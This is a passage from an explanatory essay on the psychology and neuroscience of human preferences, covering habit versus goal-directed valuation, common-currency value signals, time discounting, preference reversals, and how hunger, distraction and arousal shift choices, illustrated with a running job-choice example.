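A low w does not necessarily mean that a person is bound by habit. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that people learn to plan more when planning brings more reward.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, raise a more serious objection. They suspected that many people in these experiments were planning with a mistaken idea of how the task worked. Somebody might believe, for instance, that one of the Tibetan characters is lucky for a while and that the route makes no difference. This person would repeat a character after any win, as a habitual chooser would, but because of this belief rather than out of habit. They showed in simulations that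 a pure planner with the wrong model can look like a mixture of planning and habit, and found evidence that participants often misunderstand the task.

Feher da Silva and Hare then tried explaining the task better. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018) describes two versions with a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which gave participants a reason why a journey sometimes ended in the wrong place. With 21 people in one version and 24 in the other, the signs of habitual valuation almost vanished. The samples were small, but so was Daw and colleagues' sample of 17. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that the opposite misclassification is also possible, because fairly small changes to the design can make a simulated learner with no model look like a planner.

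The largest reply so far comes from Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, who scanned 179 people during a version of the task. Their participants, too, heard about spaceships and planets, but on average they still showed a mixture of strategies. Ding's thesis sorts the same number of participants by their choices and reaction times:

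| Pattern of behaviour | People |
|---|---|
| Mostly goal-directed | 44 |
| Mixture | 40 |
| Mostly habitual | 33 |
| None of these | 62 |

In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that often responds to value, goal-directed signals were strong only in people who planned. Habitual signals were present even in people whose choices showed no habitual influence. If these signals do reflect habitual evaluation, a person can value an action in a way that never shows in her choices. Ding and colleagues also found that people who did not plan had weaker brain signals for learning which step follows which. These people may have relied on habit because they had not learned the order of the steps, which partly supports the emphasis on faulty models.

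The study makes it hard to maintain that habitual valuation in this task results only from poor instructions. But the largest group fitted neither strategy nor a mixture of the two. Collins and Cockburn had warned that studies which measure only the balance between two strategies will force other kinds of behaviour onto that scale, such as expecting a win because one seems due, or repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. They also think each strategy is made up of smaller processes, some of which the two may share. For example, any learner, whether or not it plans, has to recognise its situation and assign a value to a reward such as a slice of apple.

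### Whether habits contain a value at all

If the running average describes human habits, making people repeat an action for long enough should create a habit. This has proved surprisingly difficult. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one laboratory study had made people insensitive to an outcome's value by overtraining them, and that two larger studies failed to replicate it.

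Nebe and colleagues trained people over several days, and separately varied how often participants chose an option and how much reward it gave. Choosing an option more often produced a stronger habit, and this kind of habit had little to do with value. The researchers also compared six laboratory measures of habit, including one from a two-step task, and found no sign that the six measured the same thing. None of them predicted how habitual people said they were in everyday life.

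The idea that repetition matters by itself is an old one. As *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recounts, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two laws over a century ago. His law of effect holds that people repeat actions that bring rewards, and his less famous law of exercise holds that they repeat what they have done before, regardless of reward. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a formula for habits of the second kind:

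H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H + α(0 − H) for the actions not taken

H is the strength of the habit, and the reward r does not appear in the equation. If the well-fed rat presses its lever seven times, each earning food it does not want, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the running average Q falls from 10 to 4.8, but the habit strength H rises from 0.5 to 0.76.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested the two ideas on seven datasets with a total of 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of several pictures. People avoided responses that had already turned out wrong when they had few pictures to learn, but with six pictures they were often about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make the other possible mistake. A learner that averages rewards should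 not do this.

The best explanation combined a quick but limited working memory with a slow process that strengthened a response each time the person gave it, right or wrong. The slow process could not have found the correct answers by itself, but working memory steered people towards them, and repetition then strengthened those responses. The resulting behaviour looks much like learning from reward.

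Other recent work also counts against the running average. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* analyses a task in which people repeatedly chose among four options and earned between 1 and 100 points each time. After each choice, the latest reward seemed to replace the chosen option's old value instead of adjusting it slightly. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found in a large dataset that good models of human learning need several flexible memories of the past, which casts doubt on all models that gradually update one number. Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don’t Feel Rewarding?* reports that neuroscientists at University College London have identified a second dopamine system. This system reinforces repeated actions whatever their outcome, so it could produce habits without value.

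These studies used different tasks from Ding and colleagues, so both sets of findings could be right. But the case for goal-directed valuation in people is now much stronger than the case for a habitual value that is a running average. If human habits mostly come from repetition, they are not a source of preference. A man who sets off towards his office on a Saturday, when he meant to go to the beach, does not prefer the office to the beach. Repetition may still create preferences indirectly. Nebe and colleagues cite studies in which choosing something seemed to make people value it more, even when they did not see what their choice had earned.

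### A poor match for feeling, judgement and intuition

It is uncertain whether Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed valuation correspond to the emotional, intuitive and explicit sources of preference, respectively. *Separate encoding of model-based and model-free valuations in the human brain* (2011) makes part of this connection by describing model-free valuation as fast and intuitive, and model-based valuation as slow and reflective. Collins and Cockburn object that the formulas don't include a person's emotional state, and that nobody has shown that the two kinds of learning correspond to implicit and explicit decisions.

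Intuition and habit can each occur without the other. Someone can drive the usual route to work out of habit, without any sense that it is the right way to go. The doctor who rushed to the three-year-old with diarrhoea had an intuition, but not a habit of abandoning morning surgery. Experience had taught the doctor to recognise that something was wrong. This is a belief about the situation, and a planner could use it as readily as a list of symptoms. Ruth's sense that offer C is the right move can't simply be a habitual value either, because she has never taken this job before. At most, she has generalised from similar choices.

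Goal-directed valuation does not require conscious reasons. Rats can't state reasons, but they meet the usual test for goal-directed valuation when they stop working for a food that made them ill. In people, planning can become automatic. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) gave participants a second mental task while they made choices. Earlier research had found that this kind of load impairs planning, but it did not impair planning in people who had already practised the main task. Such people could choose quickly and effortlessly, perhaps without being able to explain the choice, and still base it on predicted outcomes.

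Emotions fit the Pavlovian category only in part. The terrified flyer may well have a built-in tendency to avoid heights or confined spaces, which would explain why the statistics do not calm him. Ruth's dread of offer A, however, depends on what she expects, because she feels it when she imagines evenings alone in the distant city. If she learned that her closest friend was moving to the same street, the dread might lift before she had spent an evening there, much as the rats' aversion to the lever disappeared before they had tasted the salt again.

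Feelings can also enter the goal-directed sum, because the formula multiplies each probability by U(o) without specifying where U(o) comes from. Ruth could work out carefully how likely she is to be lonely in each job, but let her feelings determine how bad loneliness would be. Her explicit judgement would then depend partly on the same feelings as her emotional reaction. This complicates proposals to treat only goal-directed values as a person's real preferences, because those values may already contain the feelings the proposals are meant to filter out.

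Temptation can involve any of the three kinds of valuation. A diner who is full but takes another bite because the food is in front of him shows a Pavlovian pull against a goal. An alcoholic about to order the usual drink at a bar may be struggling with a habit. A dieter looking at an unfamiliar dessert at a party foresees both its taste and its effect on his health, and both belong to goal-directed valuation. It is simpler to suppose that one goal-directed system gives some weight to each, as Ruth does with pay and distance from family when she judges the offers explicitly, though there could be two systems, one for immediate pleasures and one for long-term results. If there is only one system, the dieter has a single valuation even if he feels divided.

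## The case for a single valuation, and the case for no stored preference

Defenders of a single valuation think that conflicts of preference are generally like the dieter's, with one system weighing everything that matters to the person. On their view, Ruth's feelings, reasons and hunches are inputs to one valuation of the jobs rather than separate valuations, and her three rankings differ because that valuation weights the inputs differently at different moments.

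Suppose Ruth scores each job out of 10 on three features. For pay and prospects, A gets 10, B gets 5 and C gets 2. For closeness to people she loves, A gets 0, B gets 9 and C gets 6. For how exciting the work would be, A gets 5, B gets 1 and C gets 9. The value of a job is the weighted average of its scores, with a weight of 0.6 on whichever feature she is thinking about most and 0.2 on each of the others.

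| Uppermost feature | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay and prospects** | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | A, B, C |
| **Closeness** | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 | B, C, A |
| **Excitement** | 5.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 | C, A, B |

One method of valuing and one set of scores produce all three of Ruth's rankings. If this is how her mind works, her conflict is between considerations rather than sources, and the sources only affect how much each consideration counts. But the example doesn't settle which weights are hers. If no set of weights is the right one, she has no single ranking of the jobs, even though she values them by a single method.

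### A common currency

Lonely evenings and salary have no shared unit, so to decide whether the extra pay makes up for the evenings, Ruth seems to need one scale on which both have a value. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency.

The idea goes back at least to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 if it happens on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the average winnings (0.5 × $1, 0.25 × $2, and so on), so the average is infinite. Yet people will not pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that people judge the game by the subjective value of money, which grows more slowly than the amount.

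*Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes a single scale of value as a central axiom of economic models of choice, and argues that internally consistent choices require such a scale. This holds in the sense that a utility function can represent a consistent ranking, but the numbers need not exist in anyone's head. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry even if he knows none. Neuroeconomists usually make the stronger claim that the brain computes values, and have looked for the neurons that do it.

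Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Experimenters offer a monkey different amounts of two juices and infer their relative values from its choices. If the monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple juice. They then look for neurons whose firing varies with these values. As *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) recounts, some cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, some track which juice the monkey chooses, and others track the value of whatever it chooses. One would expect to find the first of these signals at the start of a comparison and the other two at the end.

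*Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019) reports recordings from 786 orbitofrontal neurons in two monkeys. A significant fraction tracked one of these three quantities. Their responses typically did not depend on where the offers appeared, which suggests the cells did more than prepare a movement to one side.

Brain scans give some support to the idea that people value different kinds of options on a common scale. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (2019) compares choices between rewards at different times with choices between risky options. In both, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the difference in value between the option a person chose and the one they turned down. A common scale would explain why the same area responds in the same way to delay and to risk.

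### Money now and money later

Many people who are offered $10 today or $11 tomorrow are tempted to take the $10. If the choice is between $10 in a year and $11 in a year and a day, the same people are likely to wait the extra day. Economists often describe this pattern with two parameters. A reward worth u if it comes immediately has a present value, if it comes after t days, of

V = β × δ^t × u

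β marks down everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, and δ marks down each day of delay. If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.999, then $11 tomorrow is worth about $8.79 today, so $10 today is better. For the later pair, $10 in a year is worth about $5.55 today and $11 a day after that is worth about $6.10, so it is better to wait.

McClure, Laibson and colleagues proposed in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004) that β and δ reflect two different brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller sum and a larger one that would arrive at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks, and each participant received one of the rewards they chose.

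Several dopamine-rich areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in all the choices, and more so in difficult ones. When people turned down money they could have had that day, these lateral areas were more active than the dopamine-rich areas. When they took the money, the two were about equally active, with the dopamine-rich areas tending to be slightly more active. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people choosing between small drinks that were minutes apart.

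However, a single valuation could also produce much of this result. People put a high value on money they can have today, so an area that tracked value would be more active whenever such money was on offer. To rule this out, an experiment has to vary the value of the delayed reward while keeping the immediate one fixed.

In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) had participants choose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. They used each person's choices to estimate how much the delayed sums were worth to that person. A patient participant might value $40 in a month at $35 now, while an impatient one might value it at only $15.

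Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked these personal values of the delayed sums. McClure and colleagues had assigned all three areas to the impatient system, which should have been much less sensitive to money weeks or months away. This is strong evidence against their claim that these areas value only, or mainly, immediate rewards. The finding does not explain why the lateral areas were relatively more active when people waited. In 2012, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* still found no agreement about what each region contributes to choices over time.

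Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, suggested that one of the lateral areas has a role consistent with a single valuation. They asked 37 dieters to rate 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The dieters then chose, in a scanner, between each food and a neutral one, knowing that they would have to eat something they had chosen. Nineteen showed a good deal of self-control and 18 showed very little.

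In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much the person wanted the food. Among the dieters with self-control, it reflected both taste and health, but among the others it reflected only taste. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the lateral areas, was more active when people exercised self-control. Hare and colleagues concluded that this area changes how much health counts in a value signal that everybody has:

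V = taste + w × health

Suppose a slice of cake scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and the neutral food scores 0 for both. If w, the weight on health, is 0, the cake has a value of 2 and the dieter eats it. If w is 1.5, the cake has a value of −1 and he turns it down, without needing a second valuation to overrule the first.

This is the best evidence for describing self-control as a change of weights, but it mostly compares groups of people and doesn't show the weights changing in a single dieter who wavers over the cake. Hare and colleagues also limited their hypothesis to goal-directed decisions. A Pavlovian pull towards the plate, or a habit of eating whatever is on it, might work differently.

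### Whether the brain computes values at all

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that, contrary to what both sides of this dispute assume, choices do not normally depend on values. By "value" they mean a number that measures the worth of an option in itself, on one scale for every kind of good. They accept that people may be able to work out such numbers when they have to.

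They first point out that people rarely need values to choose. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who must cross the country will take the car, and neither needs to know what an orange is worth. If two options meet a person's needs almost equally well, it may be sensible to pick at random. People also use rules of thumb that don't calculate a total value for each option. One of them, the priority heuristic, compares the options on one feature and moves to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Ruth could use it to reject A because it is too far away and then choose between B and C on pay. In laboratory studies, people who can look up the features of several options tend to check one feature across all the options before checking the next, which would be an odd order for adding up each option's value.

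Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of bees finds a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees, but a scout examines only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and advertises it, and the sites then compete for followers until one wins. An observer could find activity in the swarm that correlated with the quality of each site, although no bee had worked out that quality.

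An animal can learn from rewards without storing what its actions are worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One well-known learning method strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. It may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the strengths don't record that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

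People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later they chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. They tended to choose the punishing option, which they were used to picking, over the rewarding option they were used to avoiding.

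The neural evidence is also less clear than it looks. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such cells register a preference between two things, which is the result of a comparison and so cannot be an input to it. In later experiments that presented offers one at a time, responses to the second offer tracked the difference between the two. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues likewise found many neurons that encoded this difference when the second option appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value at all. Researchers have also inferred value from choice, so anything that affects choice, such as attention,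 will correlate with that value too.

Researchers who think that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes value have a good answer to the point about alternatives. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) explains that these cells adjust to the range of values on offer. If a cell fires 20 times a second above its resting rate for the best offer in a session, doubling the range reduces its response to the same offer to about 10. Without correction, this would bias a monkey's choices whenever the range changed for one juice and not the other. But the monkeys' preferences between the juices stayed the same, so some later stage must take account of the range.

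They can also point to experiments that interfere with the neurons. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) describes electrical stimulation work that causally links offer values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation disrupted the monkeys' comparison of two juices without altering the value of either offer. Stimulating cells that merely reflected the monkeys' attention, or a decision made elsewhere, should not have this effect.

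These results make it likely that monkeys use something like values to choose between juices. They are weaker evidence for a common currency for all choices, because juices are much more alike than jobs are. Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test. If neurons encode an amount of value, then two unfamiliar offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of nobody who had run this test. So Ruth may well have something like a common currency for drinks and snacks, and still compare cities, friends and careers feature by feature.

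### Preferences that do not exist until somebody asks

If people did consult a stored scale of value, different ways of asking should give the same ranking. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that they often do not. They used pairs of bets in which one, the P-bet, offers a high probability of a moderate prize and the other, the $-bet, offers a low probability of a large prize. For example:

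- P-bet: a 90% chance of $10, otherwise nothing
- $-bet: a 15% chance of $60, otherwise nothing

Both bets pay $9 on average. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet. She is then asked what amount of money would be just as good as each bet, and she answers $8 for the P-bet and $12 for the $-bet. She therefore prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, considers the $-bet as good as $12, presumably prefers $12 to $8, and considers $8 as good as the P-bet. These preferences form a circle, which implies that the P-bet is better than itself.

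In a typical experiment, many more people choose the P-bet (a high chance of a smaller prize) but put a higher price on the $-bet (a low chance of a larger prize) than do the opposite. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain this, because careless answers should go both ways about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and then lower it too little to account for the odds. When people simply choose, the odds count for more.

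Slovic concluded that people often have no ranking of the bets before they are asked, and that they construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the woman's choice or her prices reveal her true preference. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires. He argues that they improvise answers when they need them, and are fairly consistent because they draw on memories of what they thought and did before. Ruth would then be improvising all three of her rankings, including one when she compares salaries and another when she pictures herself in each city.

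Some economists reply that people may be answering different questions when they price things and when they choose between them. A person can think that a painting is worth more than a sofa and still prefer to have the sofa. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tried to avoid this problem by asking only about the ethics of two cancer treatment programmes. One programme gave patients a better chance of survival, and the other spared them more suffering. For some questions, people chose between the programmes or rated them. For others, they filled in a missing survival figure to make the programmes equally ethical.

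Across three studies with 500 participants in total, people gave survival more priority when they filled in the number than when they chose between the programmes or rated them, and more when they saw the programmes side by side than one after the other. Lemli and Landy relate this to earlier research in which filling in a number or comparing options side by side encouraged deliberation, while choosing and rating drew attention to features with more emotional force.

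If that is correct, reversals may happen because different questions draw on different sources. Ruth would probably calculate if a researcher asked for the lowest salary at which she would take offer A, but would probably talk about her dread if asked how much she liked the sound of it. Such reversals would show that she has no single stored ranking, but each source could still have its own stable ranking.

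*Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people use memory to construct their preferences. Participants chose between pairs of candy bars. They included 31 epilepsy patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, 30 patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. Choices sometimes ran in a circle, as when someone took Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars and Mars over Rolo. Patients with hippocampal damage chose this way in 6.1% of the possible sets of three, compared with 3.4% for the other patients and 2.8% for the healthy group. All three groups made very few such errors when picking the larger of two numbers.

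Enkavi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people construct preferences from past experiences. But picking the larger number is much easier than choosing between candy bars, so the patients may have had trouble with hard choices in general. The same errors would also occur if people stored a ready-made ranking in memory and that memory was damaged. And healthy people were consistent about 97% of the time, so if they were constructing their preferences, they constructed nearly the same ones each time.

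### Stable preferences with noisy answers

The argument from preference reversals assumes that if a person has a stable preference, their choices and stated valuations will match, apart from errors that cancel out. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is wrong. In the paper's model, each person has one true value for a gamble, and their choices and stated valuations both reflect it with random errors, which may be larger in one task than in the other.

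Suppose everyone in a group truly values a gamble at $14, and so prefers it to a certain $12. Their errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $4 when they choose and $2 when they state a value. About 31% will then choose the $12, but only about 16% will state a value below $12. The group looks more cautious when choosing than when stating a value, although nobody's preference has changed.

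Errors like these can push a proportion towards one half, but not past it. If preferences are stable, the majority should therefore favour the same option in both tasks. For a mixed group, this follows only if the errors are symmetric and unrelated to people's preferences, and the preferences are spread symmetrically around their average.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the test to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversals, and to 424 more from two recent studies of risky choice. They found the familiar pattern, with people more cautious in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. But the majority favoured one option in choices and the other in valuations in only 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the newer ones. After allowing for chance variation in samples of this size, they found that only 20% of the earlier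 experiments and 12% of the newer ones clearly contradicted stable preferences, and the rest were compatible with them.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because half of all possible pairs of proportions would pass it. The newer studies allow a stricter test, because the same people made choices and gave valuations. Their data form 84 groupings, each with one valuation task, several related choices and an average of 815 people. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors both follow normal distributions. They estimated the average underlying value that people put on a gamble when choosing and when valuing, and tested whether the two averages were equal. They rejected equality in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) with one statistical method and in 69 (82%) with another.

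The differences had no consistent direction. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations in 54% of the groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The direction did seem to depend on the kind of problem. When the alternative to a gamble was a certain sum, people tended to be more cautious in choices if the gamble had two possible outcomes, and in valuations if it had three. When both options were gambles with two outcomes, people showed no clear tendency.

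O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that a rejection may mean only that one of their assumptions is false. The median valuation was $2.77 above the mean, which suggests that the assumption of symmetry does not quite hold. The questions also differed between the stricter test, where participants stated an amount of money that would make two options equally good, and the original experiments, where Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for a separate price for each bet. It is therefore too early to say that the original pattern has no direction in individuals.

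The reanalysis removes one objection to a single valuation, since the difference between the proportions in most of these experiments could come from noise. But it counts against the simplest version of that view, that a person has one stored value for each option and reads it off with random error. Random error would not make people more cautious in choices than in valuations for one kind of gamble, and less cautious for another. A single valuation could produce this pattern if the question changed its weights, as the uppermost feature does in Ruth's table. Its defenders would then have to say which question brings out the right weights.

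A difference between group proportions does not show that anybody lacks a stable preference, so the view that preferences are constructed loses much of its best-known evidence. The stricter test provides new evidence for that view, though it depends on more assumptions. Its results also make it harder to argue that nothing is stored. In a typical grouping, the estimates imply a correlation of at least 0.38 between the preferences behind people's choices and those behind their valuations, so something about each person carries over from one question to the next. Memories of past experience might be enough to explain this, as might a rough ranking whose details people work out later.

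Noise alone does not explain Ruth's case well. If she had one ranking and reported it with random errors, her answers would vary from day to day, but A would not come last every time she pictured the move and first every time she did the sums.

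## When feeling disagrees with explicit judgement

Psychologists have tried to produce disagreements like Ruth's by giving people something else to think about or by questioning them when they are hungry or sexually aroused. They have also studied patients whose brain damage has dulled their emotions.

These experiments usually find that people choose differently in different conditions, which can happen for several reasons. A person may have two rankings at once, one from feeling and one from judgement, and act on whichever is stronger at the time. She may have a single ranking that changes with the state of her body. Or her ranking may stay the same, but she applies it while too distracted to think of something that matters to her.

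### Cake or fruit salad

Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, gave 165 students a number to memorise and sent them one at a time to another room, where they would have to recall it. On the way, each student stopped at a cart displaying chocolate cake and fruit salad, and took a ticket for one of them. Some students had a seven-digit number to remember and others had a two-digit number. Shiv and Fedorikhin expected the cake to attract people automatically, whereas thinking about its effects would take mental effort, which the long number would leave less room for. Some students saw the real snacks and others saw photographs. The percentages choosing cake were:

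| | Long number | Short number |
|---|---|---|
| **Real snacks** | 63% | 41% |
| **Photographs** | 42% | 45% |

The long number made a difference only when the food was real. The estimate of 22 percentage points is very rough because each group had only about 40 students. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 point to 43.

A second experiment, with 69 students and real snacks, found the effect only in people who described themselves as impulsive. In the more impulsive half, 84% of those given the long number chose cake, compared with 40% of those given the short one. In the other half, the figures were 38% and 37%.

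This looks like a contest between two rankings, but some students may have chosen the cake without thinking about their health, and so without having a second ranking. Afterwards, students who had seen the real cake reported being equally drawn to it whichever number they had memorised, and agreed that it was a much less healthy and sensible choice than the fruit salad. The length of the number seemed to change only whether they acted on the feeling or the judgement. But they gave these ratings after they had recalled the number and could stop thinking about it, so the ratings do not show what was on their minds at the cart. Those with the long number remembered having fewer thoughts while choosing (2.3 on average, against 3.5).

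In a follow-up, about 90% of the people who picked cake while remembering a number said straight afterwards that they would not change their minds. If they had overlooked something they cared about, we might expect more of them to switch to the fruit salad. But they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Dynamics of self-control during choice and post-choice consumption quantity* (Oh and Mukhopadhyay, 2024), 671 students were offered real M&M's or almonds while they remembered either two digits or eight. The longer number raised the share choosing M&M's from 61% to 78% among students who did little to restrict their eating, but about 60% of those who restricted it more chose M&M's either way. Impulsivity made no difference this time, although the questionnaire used to measure it was not very reliable.

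In a separate test, students estimated that the M&M's had about 50% more calories than the almonds, but the almonds had slightly more (220 in 40 grams, against 196). Someone who chose almonds to save calories would have been following an explicit judgement based on a mistake.

In a larger, preregistered experiment reported in *Availability of healthier vs. less healthy food and food choice* (Pechey and Marteau, 2018), 1,509 British adults chose from pictures of snacks while remembering a number such as 8529713 or the much easier 7777777. The harder number had no significant effect. This agrees with what Shiv and Fedorikhin found for photographs, but it doesn't test their result for real food.

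Distraction may also make people more open to outside temptations such as advertising. In *The effects of food advertising and cognitive load on food choices*, Zimmerman and Shimoga (2014) showed 351 adults television advertisements for food or for other things, and gave some of them a demanding mental task. The food advertisements led people with the demanding task to choose 43% more unhealthy snacks, but had no significant effect on the others. A significant result in only one group is fairly weak evidence that the advertisements affected the two groups differently.

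### Snacks chosen a week ahead

A full stomach changes what people want without making it any harder to think. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, visited 200 employees at their workplaces in Amsterdam and offered each of them a free snack in a week's time. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again. The last two columns give the percentages choosing an unhealthy snack:

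| First choice | Snack arrives | A week ahead | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| **Full** | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| **Hungry** | Full | 44% | 82% |
| **Full** | Full | 26% | 70% |

People took some account of how hungry they would be, since they ordered more unhealthy snacks for an afternoon when they would be hungry than for after lunch. But their hunger when they ordered also affected their choice, even though it was irrelevant to what they would want a week later. Of those whose snack would arrive after lunch, 44% ordered something unhealthy if they were hungry when they chose, compared with 26% if they were full.

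The economist George Loewenstein calls this an empathy gap. People in a "cold" state, such as being calm or full, find it hard to imagine what they will want in a "hot" one, such as hunger, fear or craving, and vice versa. In one study he helped conduct, heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose a week later about half as highly as addicts still waiting for theirs. A preference ranking that changes with bodily state explains these results well. However, Read and van Leeuwen did not measure hunger directly, and people may want chocolate at half past four for other reasons.

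People in every group chose more unhealthy snacks on the day, and hunger does not explain why. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 switched to something unhealthy, while only five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Many switched even though their hunger had not changed. Of the 37 who had ordered fruit and were full both times, 23 switched. They could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is, but they demand more self-control of themselves in the future than they are willing to exercise now.

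One could say that judgement chooses for next week and feeling chooses for today. But a single valuation would also produce the switch if it counted everything that isn't immediate at half its value, as in the formula for money now and money later. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with two periods. Suppose fruit is worth 25 when a person eats it and 200 later on, because of its benefits to health, while chocolate is worth 100 in each period. If she is about to eat, the values are:

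Fruit: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

Chocolate: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

If she is choosing in advance, both periods lie in the future:

Fruit: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5

Chocolate: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100

A person can order the fruit and later eat the chocolate while using the same rule both times and forgetting nothing. The snack experiment doesn't show whether people choose this way or have two separate valuations, and brain scans of people choosing between immediate and delayed rewards have not settled the question either.

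### Calm and aroused

Hunger is a mild state compared with sexual arousal. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students at Berkeley to answer questions about sex on a laptop in private. Twenty-four of them answered both when calm and when they had aroused themselves, on different days. The answers ran from 0 for "no" through 50 for "possibly" to 100 for "yes". These are some of the averages:

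| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| **Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws?** | 92 | 92 |
| **Can a woman who is a good friend pass on an infection?** | 86 | 89 |
| **Does a condom reduce pleasure?** | 66 | 78 |
| **Would you always use one with a new partner of unknown history?** | 88 | 69 |
| **Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chances?** | 30 | 51 |

The men knew the risks equally well whether calm or aroused, but were less willing to guard against them when aroused. This suggests that arousal changes how much the risks matter to people compared with pleasure, rather than simply making them forget the risks. Twelve of the men answered the questions when calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly. Their preferences seem to have changed with arousal and then changed back.

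The questions were about situations in which the men would probably be aroused, so a man who knew himself well should have given the same answers in both states. The difference suggests that at least one set of predictions was wrong. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect the predictions made when calm, but they did not observe what the men did in such situations. Arousal may also have made the men more willing to admit to things, but they point out that answers to embarrassing questions did not change more than answers to harmless ones.

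Imhoff and Schmidt's *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* also points out that the aroused men had to switch between pictures, questions and a scale of their own arousal, all with one hand. If this made some of them answer carelessly, low averages would have drifted up towards the middle of the scale. The average rose from 36 to 53 on the questions where arousal was supposed to raise the answers.

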